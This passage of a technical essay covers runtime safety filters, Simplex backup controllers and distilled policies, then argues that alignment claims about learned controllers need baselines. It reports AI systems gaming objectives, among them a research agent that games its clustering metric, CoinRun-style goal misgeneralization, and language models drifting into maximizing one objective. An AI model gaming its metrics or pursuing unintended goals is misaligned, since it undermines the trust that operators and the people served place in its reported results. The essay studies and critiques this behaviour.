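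$$\min_{u}\ \big(u-u_{\text{policy}}\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\big(f(x,u)\big)\ge(1-a)\,h(x),\qquad -2\le u\le 2$$

Here $u$ is the cart's acceleration. Suppose the cart acts every 0.1 seconds, $a$ is 0.5, and the policy commands a constant speed. With 0.40 metres left at 1 metre per second, $h$ is 0.15, so $h$ must be at least 0.075 after the next step. At constant speed it would fall to 0.05. The filter therefore applies the least braking that keeps $h$ at 0.075, which is about 0.46 metres per second squared.

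| Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | $h$ (m) | Policy's proposal (m/s²) | Filter's action (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.075 | 0 | −1.16 |
| 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0 | −1.51 |

Full braking leaves $h$ unchanged, so the filter always has a permitted action. For a complicated plant, the hard part is finding a formula with this property.

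The guarantee holds only if the cart can brake as hard as the filter assumes. If a wet floor limits braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the same filter brakes too late and the cart overshoots the limit by about 2 cm. Replacing $v^2/4$ with $v^2/3$ keeps the cart safe on any floor where it can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared or more, but the cart then starts to slow down earlier, with 0.53 metres left instead of 0.45.

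Schoellig and colleagues describe two other kinds of filter. Reachability analysis works backwards from the unsafe states to find the largest possible safe set, usually on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 points, and a drone with 12 state variables would need $10^{24}$. A predictive filter avoids computing the whole safe set by looking, at every step, for a backup plan that starts with the proposed action and ends in a small region known to be safe. If it can't find one, it changes the action as little as possible.

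### What filters prevent and what they cost

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two safety filters on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering areas that represent people. One filter used a very crude model of the robot, a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, and limited the robot's speed towards a protected area to $\alpha$ times the remaining distance. The other filter was a neural network trained together with the walking policy. The table converts the reported safety rates into numbers of runs.

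| Filter | Runs that entered a protected area, out of 4,096 | Share of the unfiltered score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 804 | 100% |
| Crude model, $\alpha=0$ | 2 | 86% |
| Crude model, $\alpha=0.1$ | 2 | 90% |
| Crude model, $\alpha=1$ | 12 | 97% |
| Crude model, $\alpha=5$ | 213 | 98% |
| Learned | 2 | 97% |

A high $\alpha$ is dangerous in the cart example. With $\alpha=5$ per second, the rule lets the cart move at 1 metre per second until 0.2 metres remain, but the cart needs 0.25 metres to stop from that speed. The crude model leaves out the braking distance, so engineers must compensate with a low $\alpha$.

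The learned filter was as safe as the most cautious crude filters and reduced performance far less. However, it has no formal guarantee, and it adds a second opaque component to the one it supervises. The comparison also favours the learned filter, because the crude filter was attached to a walking policy that had never trained with it.

Strong pushes were much harder to handle. When each run began with a push, the robot stayed out of the protected areas in 21.5% of runs without a filter, 84.5% with the best crude filter and 85.5% with the learned one. The learned controller sometimes let the robot lose its balance and fall away from the person, which the study counted as safe. In some runs, contact may have been unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated their controller on a real humanoid but did not measure how often it failed.

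Training the policy with its filter in place improves its performance substantially. On a simulated car that earned points for circling quickly, the policy scored 19.2 when it trained through the learned filter and 9.0 when it didn't. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) explains that a policy trained this way learns strategies that avoid needless overrides. The policy may also come to depend on the filter, since it never experiences what its unsafe proposals would have done, and in that case the two are not independent layers of protection.

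In theory, a filter need not reduce performance in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained and used with a perfect filter can do as well as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter blocks every action that leaves the largest safe set and allows all others. The proof also assumes that training starts from safe states and that the learning algorithm finds the best policy.

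The experiments used two simulated driving tasks with five seeds each. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to rest. With this filter there were no violations, and the policies scored at least as well as unfiltered ones. A second filter, which relied on a neural estimate of safety, allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter. The first filter used the simulator itself as its model, an advantage that isn't available for any real plant.

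### Handing over to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture temporarily replaces the policy instead of adjusting its actions. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover, so engineers must first work out the states from which it can do so. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component tend to share its faults, so a second copy of the policy would be a poor backup.

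Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex controller for a real pendulum that balances upright on a rotating arm. A small neural network normally keeps it balanced, and a backup controller multiplies two angles and two speeds by fixed gains. A monitor uses the same four numbers to calculate an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup is known to recover. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network regains control once the index falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching.

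Calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds. The network, including communication, took up to 3,976 of the 4,000 microseconds available per step, and the monitor also switches if the network is late. The monitor does not predict the next state, so one very bad command could in principle push the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts, although this never happened in the experiments.

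The main drawback was the engineering time. Nesti and colleagues ran the backup under a separate operating system on the same chip to protect it from faults and cyberattacks, so they had to divide processors, sensors and ports between the two systems. This took several rounds of redesign on a second machine, a small rover.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a guarantee carries over to a real delivery robot, which has to stay within 1 metre of its path. The backup uses the pure pursuit steering rule with two settings, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that gets the robot back to the path sooner. For each setting, a laptop needed about 100 minutes to compute the states from which the backup can recover. On the robot, the check took 0.028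 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

The researchers deliberately reversed the main controller's steering for a few seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor looked one step ahead and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the real robot, the same monitor let it stray by up to 11.4 metres, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors and the monitor acted too late. When the monitor looked 10 steps ahead, three violations remained, the worst at 1.11 metres. With 15 steps, the robot stayed within 0.69 metres. This result is good, but the researchers got it by adjusting the monitor until the violations stopped, so the original proof no longer supports it.

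The team also used the monitor to supervise a neural controller trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the backup took over about once per run for roughly a second. The team made no comparison runs without the monitor, so we can't tell how many violations it prevented.

Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex to barrier filters partly because a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which wears out motors. For many nonlinear plants, the filter's optimization also has no reliable maximum computing time. The drawback of Simplex is that if engineers can prove recovery only from a small region, the backup will take over often and the policy will be of little use.

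### If a filter needs a model, why not use an optimizer?

A filter needs a model and a fallback that works, and a plant that has both seems to have everything an optimizer needs.

The objection is hardest to answer for predictive filters. Like MPC, they use a model, limits and a planning horizon. They differ mainly in their objective, which is to stay close to the policy's proposal. Replacing that objective with the task's own would make the filter an MPC. In *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026), the filter for a walking robot searches for safer footholds with a full physics model, because simpler models can't represent the whole body. A team that can run this search on a real robot could try using it to control the robot directly.

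However, an optimizer may fail for reasons other than a poor model, as in the drone race, where the problem was the objective. A safety filter needs limits to enforce but not a task objective, so a good model can support a filter even when the optimizer can't express the task or finish its calculation in time.

The other reply is that a rough model may be enough for safety but not for good performance. Engineers need only a lower limit on the cart's braking to keep it from hitting the wall, but to drive it as fast as possible they also need to know how the motor responds and when the wheels slip. The crude filter on the humanoid supports this reply, since it reduced violations from 804 to 2 even though its model did not include legs or balance.

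This reply holds only if the plant has a safe state that is easy to reach, such as standing still, and engineers know which direction of error is dangerous and how large the error can be. The rover in Nesti and colleagues' second test met both conditions. Its monitor used fixed distances at which the rover had to slow down or stop, rather than equations of motion. The researchers set these distances by experiment on a slippery floor. When they threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

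Many safety-critical plants don't meet these conditions. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a humanoid robot may have no safe action left after someone shoves it. For a reactor that is most profitable near its temperature limit, the safety margin may cost too much. An accurate model would allow a smaller margin, but engineers could also use it to build a good MPC.

In a simpler test by Zhang and colleagues, a filter based on the rough model could not keep a simulated vehicle both safe and fast. The vehicle had to stay between two boundaries, although its reward encouraged it to cross them. With a cautious setting, it stayed inside in 99.95% of runs but scored 10% worse than with an exact barrier function. With a less cautious setting, it crossed a boundary in every run.

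Even where a rough model is accurate enough to justify a safety filter, it doesn't justify the learned policy being filtered. Engineers with the same model could build an MPC with a generous safety margin, or apply the filter to an ordinary controller. The humanoid study shows that filters make a learned policy safer, but not that the filtered policy is the best choice, because it tested neither an MPC nor a hand-designed walking controller.

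### Training with a filter and then removing it

A policy that has learned to avoid overrides might no longer need its filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid's policy in simulation with a barrier filter and a reward for proposing safe actions, then removed the filter. The real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. Removing the filter saves onboard computing and avoids filtering based on noisy measurements.

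The filter uses a rule designed for continuous time, while the simulator advances in steps of length $\Delta t$. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

$$h\big(x(k)\big)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)^k\,h\big(x(0)\big)-\frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t}$$

where $\alpha$ again limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. The last term is the error caused by taking steps, and it disappears as the steps become shorter. This bound covers a simplified model of the robot while the filter is active. It doesn't apply to the finished policy, which acts alone and could still choose an unsafe action in a situation that training rarely covered. For a safety-critical role, removing the filter saves a little computing and gives up the only part of the design with a proof.

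### Replacing the network with a tree or a program

Engineers can instead use distillation, fitting a readable controller to the network's decisions and installing only that controller.

Copying recorded decisions is not enough, because a small mistake can take the plant to states that the network never visited. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this by letting a decision tree control the plant, recording the action the network would take in each state the tree reaches, and fitting a new tree to the enlarged set of examples. States where a wrong action would do more harm get more weight. On a cart that balances a pole and a simplified version of the video game Pong, the trees performed as well as the networks, and the researchers could prove properties of the trees, such as stability.

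These tasks have few measurements. Trees become unwieldy when a decision depends on a combination of measurements, because each question usually compares one measurement with a fixed threshold. Suppose a network has learned to brake the cart fully when $d<v^2/4$, at speeds up to 1 metre per second. A safe tree with two speed bands has to brake at 0.25 metres for every speed above 0.5 metres per second. At 0.51 metres per second, that is almost four times the distance the cart needs. Ten speed bands reduce the largest excess to less than 5 cm, but ten bands for each of six measurements would give a million combinations, too many for anyone to read.

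A program can express the same rule in one line with the formula $v^2/4$, if the search for a program considers such formulas. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues used a neural policy to guide a search for programs that drive a simulated racing car. The resulting programs could drive more smoothly than neural policies and transferred more easily to new tracks.

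A distilled controller still needs its own tests, since it will differ from the network in some situations and may have copied the network's mistakes. If it performs much worse, the engineers have learned how much performance they would give up for readability in that role. They also have to compare it with a readable controller built without a network. Ruddick's TreeC searches for decision trees directly, and AI coding agents can write control programs from scratch, so distillation is worth the effort mainly when the network has found a strategy that those methods missed.

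## What baselines show about alignment claims

Engineers can read a distilled program to find out what it will do, but they have to infer what an opaque network will do from its behaviour. Some developers also claim that a learned controller is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its designers or users intend, even in situations it was not trained on. A high test score is weak evidence for this claim without other controllers' scores on the same test for comparison.

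### Three claims about a learned controller

The developers of a heater policy for the ward of premature babies could claim that:

- it scores well, keeping the average temperature near 24 °C at low cost;
- it respects its constraints, keeping the air between 22 and 26 °C in all the conditions that the tests or proofs covered;
- it pursues the intended goal, which is to keep the babies safely warm.

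Measurements or proofs can establish the first two claims for stated conditions, but the third also covers conditions that nobody has tried. Suppose the policy reads a wall thermometer and a sensor in each cot, and all of them gave the same reading throughout training. A policy that had learned to keep only the wall thermometer warm would have a perfect record. If nurses then moved the cots to a draughty window, it would keep the wall thermometer warm while the cots cooled.

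A good score therefore supports the third claim only if a controller without the intended goal would probably have scored worse. Bayes's rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{goal}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{no goal}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{goal})}{P(\text{no goal})}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{goal})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{no goal})}$$

Suppose an auditor thinks a policy is equally likely to protect the cots or the wall thermometer. With the cots in their usual place, both policies always pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even a thousand passes leave the odds unchanged. With the cots by the window, a policy that protects the cots might pass 95% of tests, while one that protects the thermometer might pass 30% by luck. One pass then raises the probability that the policy has the intended goal to 76%, and three independent passes raise it to 97%. The auditor can estimate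 the 30% pass rate only by testing a controller that lacks the intended goal.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a trivial agent on τ-bench, in which AI agents handle airline customers' requests. The agent returned only empty responses, yet it passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an unchanged database as success. A developer might have cited passes on these tasks as evidence that an agent follows the airline's rules, even though an agent that does nothing also passes them. At least seven of the ten popular benchmarks assessed in the paper had reported no result for a trivial agent.

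### Wrong objective or imperfect policy

Let $J_{\text{true}}$ measure how well a controller does by the standard people actually care about, with higher scores being better. Suppose the best possible controller scores 100, a controller that perfectly optimizes the written objective scores 90, and the learned policy scores 84. The policy's shortfall of 16 points has two parts:

$$\underbrace{J_{\text{true}}(\text{best})-J_{\text{true}}(\text{written optimum})}_{100-90=10}\;+\;\underbrace{J_{\text{true}}(\text{written optimum})-J_{\text{true}}(\text{policy})}_{90-84=6}$$

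The 10 points are lost because the written objective is wrong. The other 6 are lost because the policy doesn't take the actions that score best on that objective. It may have been trained too briefly, failed in unfamiliar conditions or learned a different goal.

Engineers can measure the 6 points with a strong optimizer. They give it the same written objective as the policy, run it in the same conditions, and score both by the true standard. They should first check that the optimizer does at least as well as the policy on the written objective. If it doesn't, it is a poor approximation of the optimum, and the split is unreliable.

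The second part can also be negative. Suppose the ward's written objective counts only energy use and a minimum of 22 °C at the wall. The optimizer holds the wall at exactly 22 °C because warmer air uses more energy. A policy that optimizes less well drifts around 23 °C, which happens to suit the babies by the window, and scores 93, so the second part is −3. The higher score isn't evidence that the policy has better intentions, since further training on the same objective could lower it towards 90. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a similar danger in policies that plan with an internal model. If the rewards they plan for are biased, a more accurate model of the world can make them better at pursuing the wrong goal.

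Sometimes several actions score almost equally well on the written objective but differ in how well they serve the real goal. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* describes a set of tests in a miniature greenhouse that scored controllers only on temperature error. The RL policy left the fan running almost all the time, so the heater had to run continuously to offset it. MPC, whose objective also ignored energy, followed the temperature closely without this waste. When the objective also penalized equipment use, the RL policy ran the fan only when the greenhouse needed cooling. One optimizer's plan therefore shows only one of several real outcomes that the written objective allows, so engineers should compare a few different near-optimal plans.

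Measuring the 10 points requires evidence about what people want, such as nurses' complaints, the occasions when they override the heater, or their choices between sample plans. No optimizer can make this measurement, because it takes the objective as given. The written objective doesn't contain the evidence either, and its weights may only be tuning devices, like the battery's fictitious wear charge.

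Optimizing hard can at least expose a bad objective early. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an AI research agent had to improve a system that sorts items into nested groups, and its metric rewarded groups whose members were alike. The agent raised the score by making more and smaller groups, until the deepest ones held a single item each and the hierarchy was useless. The engineers then limited the number of levels and added another measure. In 15 runs with more than 150 attempts, the agent never met all three criteria for a usable hierarchy at once, and the paper concludes that the criteria conflict. They may, but proving it would take more than repeated failure by one agent, such as an optimizer that also computes a bound on the best possible result, like the one for the battery's linear program.

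### Full reward in training, another goal afterwards

A policy can fail even when its designers wrote the right objective. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the classic demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained neural networks to play simple video games from the screen image, on many different computer-generated levels, and then changed one feature of the levels.

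| Game | Training | Test | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in any reachable place | Ran to the end, often past the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with symbols | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
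| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. The policy learned to avoid obstacles and enemies and still did so in the test, but it headed for the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. *CoinRun* (2023) formally defines it as a policy maximizing some other reward both in training and afterwards, when doing so also maximizes the intended reward only in training.

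Because the reward was right, the second part accounts for the whole shortfall in CoinRun. A path planner with the same reward would go to the coin wherever it lay. Comparing the planner with the learned agent only on the training levels would not have revealed this difference, since both would have collected every coin. The maze with symbols is less clear because its training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape. Choosing the gem was therefore a mistake only if the designers had wanted the agent to seek lines.

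Langosco and colleagues included a baseline in their CoinRun experiments, a policy that could not see the coin. It still collected some coins by accidentally running into them. The trained policy missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level. So the coin had some influence on the trained policy, although someone watching the recordings might have concluded that it had none.

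Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But designers have to anticipate the confusion before they can train against it, and a partial remedy may not be enough. In the maze with cheese, the policy kept relying on location when the cheese's position varied within a small region, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

The researchers let the CoinRun policy walk through the wall at the end of the level to find out what it was pursuing. It kept going right in all 114 trials. The second network, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. An auditor who inspected only that network would have predicted that the policy would stop at the wall.

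A policy that fails in a new situation may be pursuing an unintended goal, or it may be unable to act competently there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) therefore applies the term in its title only if the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues tested a way to distinguish the two cases in a small grid world. Their method compares two explanations of a policy's path, that it was heading for some square or that it was following fixed habits without a goal. The goal explanation got a probability of 99.99% for a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 6.7% for one that got stuck when it started from a new square. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

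### Agents that failed at easier games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified versions of Atari games they had mastered. The researchers changed values in the console's memory during play. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was moving towards the agent.

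The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames and had no practice on the changed versions. About 130 people each learned one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. Across 15 games with one change each, people's scores rose in 13 and fell in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the algorithms that learned from the screen image, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15, and the others lost more. Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image did better on the changed versions. The best of them, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% in nine games.

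A high score in Pong can be misleading. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can judge the ball's height by watching the paddle, and earlier work had shown that agents did this. Maps of the image regions that influenced an agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played properly. The maps therefore did not reveal the shortcut, but freezing the opponent did.

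Blüml and colleagues call such policies misaligned, which the evidence doesn't establish for most of the games. A Pong agent that misses the ball when the opponent freezes can no longer locate the ball. That is a failure of capability, and nothing suggests that the agent is pursuing something other than points. In Kangaroo, agents do seem to have the wrong priority, because they fight enemies when the mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her joey. But punching enemies earns points, so at least some of that failure comes from the objective as written.

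The comparison with people also exaggerates the difference. The researchers picked changes that had already lowered most agents' scores and that they expected people to handle well. People could also keep learning during the last 15 minutes, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. Still, these advantages do not easily explain a large drop in an easier game. Averages can also hide such a drop. IMPALA's average across the altered games was still above the level of expert humans. The study used random play and human players as baselines. A scripted rule that always moves the chicken forward would have shown how little skill Freeway requires once the cars have stopped.

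### Language models as controllers

Researchers have started to let language models choose control actions, and they compare these models with widely different baselines. In the greenhouse study, the lead of model predictive control over reinforcement learning and GPT-4o was inconclusive because the thermometer was accurate only to within 0.5 °C. GPT-4o gave a reason for each setting, which is convenient for operators, but the stated reason may not be what determined the setting.

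Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, compare a language model working from a prompt alone with versions that can consult past data or a predictive model. They report in the abstract that the simplest version produces "viable control". It is hard to judge how good that control is without a thermostat or a model predictive controller (MPC) for comparison.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports failures in language models given long, simple tasks, such as keeping a quantity near a target, harvesting a renewable resource sustainably, or balancing two objectives with diminishing returns. The models often behaved well for many steps and clearly understood the objectives, then drifted into maximizing a single one. The paper compares this drift to the behavior of a runaway optimizer.

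Here too, a baseline would show that the tasks were feasible and how much value was lost to drift. Suppose 100 units of effort are split between two objectives, and the value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$. An even split gives 14.1, while putting everything into one objective gives 10, a loss of 29%. Any optimizer that maximizes this formula finds the even split, so the formula doesn't cause the loss. Keeping one quantity near a target needs only a simple rule like a thermostat's. If that rule succeeds where a language model drifts, the comparison shows that the task isn't too hard and that the model's success would have been poor evidence of good values.

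*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough set of baselines, although its language models analyse a power grid and do not control it. The simulated grid has 1,035 pairs of lines that could fail at once. An agent may check 80 of these pairs and must report the 20 that cause the worst overloads. The table gives the average share of the 20 worst pairs that each method checked and reported.

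| Method | Share of the 20 worst cases |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Rule that checks the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| Exhaustive search of all 1,035 pairs | 100% |

GPT-5.5 did much worse than the simple rule, although it beat random choice by enough to appear to understand the grid fairly well. It had the rule's ranking among its tools and could have matched the rule by checking the first 80 pairs on the list. Qwen3.5 did exactly as well as another scripted ranking, and no better than chance. These results cover eight variants of one small grid. Newer models may do better, and researchers can use the same baselines to measure any improvement.

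Two other papers compare language models with conventional methods more narrowly. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026), language models searched for the lowest point of a standard test function. Two classical search rules approached it smoothly, while the language models were slower and more erratic. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares language models working alone with versions that are allowed to report only numbers from a trusted solver. That comparison measures what the solver adds, but engineers would also have to run the solver alone to learn what the language model adds.

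| Study | Simple rule | Optimizer or full search | Trivial or random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse study | No | MPC | No |
| Rasheed and colleagues | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | None in the abstract |
| Pihlakas and Kuriakose | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | None in the abstract |
| Mylonas and colleagues | Several | Exhaustive search | Random choice |

### Two objections to this use of baselines

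The tasks for which alignment matters most have no computable optimum. Nobody can calculate the best possible answer to an upset airline customer or the best way to run a company. As a result, engineers often can't divide the shortfall into its two parts.

Much of the method still works, however, when engineers can't compute an optimum. The empty-response agent exposed the flaw in τ-bench without one. Engineers can sometimes calculate an upper limit instead. If no controller could score above 100, a policy that scores 84 is at most 16 points below the best possible score. They can also shrink the task until an optimizer can solve it, as in *BioBlue*'s simple environments, though good behaviour in the small version may not carry over to the full one. Where none of this is possible, developers can still report the score and the violations they measured, but they have less reason to say that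 the system pursues the intended goal.

Another objection is that an optimizer may match a learned policy's behaviour without having the property that developers claim for the policy. A thermostat can keep a ward as warm as an attentive nurse does, but that doesn't show that the nurse is indifferent to the babies. Likewise, equal performance by an MPC and a learned policy can't refute the claim that the policy has the right goal.

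That is correct, but the tie does refute the argument from the score. If an MPC that knows nothing about babies gets the same result, the result can't be the reason to believe that the policy cares about them. The developers then need either a test where the two explanations predict different behaviour, such as moving the cots, or evidence from inside the network. They also need to check internal evidence against behaviour, because CoinRun's value network pointed to a different goal from the one the policy pursued.

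Pursuing the intended goal is supposed to matter most when something unforeseen happens and following the written objective would lead to bad decisions. If the learned policy handles such cases better than the optimizer, that is evidence for the developers' claim, so they should want the comparison. If it handles them only equally well, the ward is no safer, whether or not the policy pursues the intended goal.

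### Baselines that an alignment claim should report

The usual ladder of baselines measures performance. A claim about goals also needs controllers that lack the goal, and test conditions in which that lack would show. Developers who call a learned controller aligned should report results for:

1. A trivial policy that does nothing, repeats one action or acts at random. If it passes, the test is too easy to support the claim.
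2. A policy that can't perceive what the learned controller supposedly pursues, like the one for which the coin is invisible.
3. A simple rule that follows the most plausible wrong goal, such as "run right" or "warm the wall thermometer". Someone other than the developers should suggest some of these rules, because developers who had thought of a shortcut would probably have trained against it.
4. A tuned optimizer with the same written objective and the same information as the policy, scored on both the written objective and the true standard.
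5. An oracle, an upper limit or a skilled person, to show that the intended goal was still achievable after the conditions changed. People should get a stated amount of practice, and the report should say whether the policy could keep learning too.

Developers should publish results for each changed condition separately, because an average over 100 levels could hide a complete failure on the five where the coin had moved.
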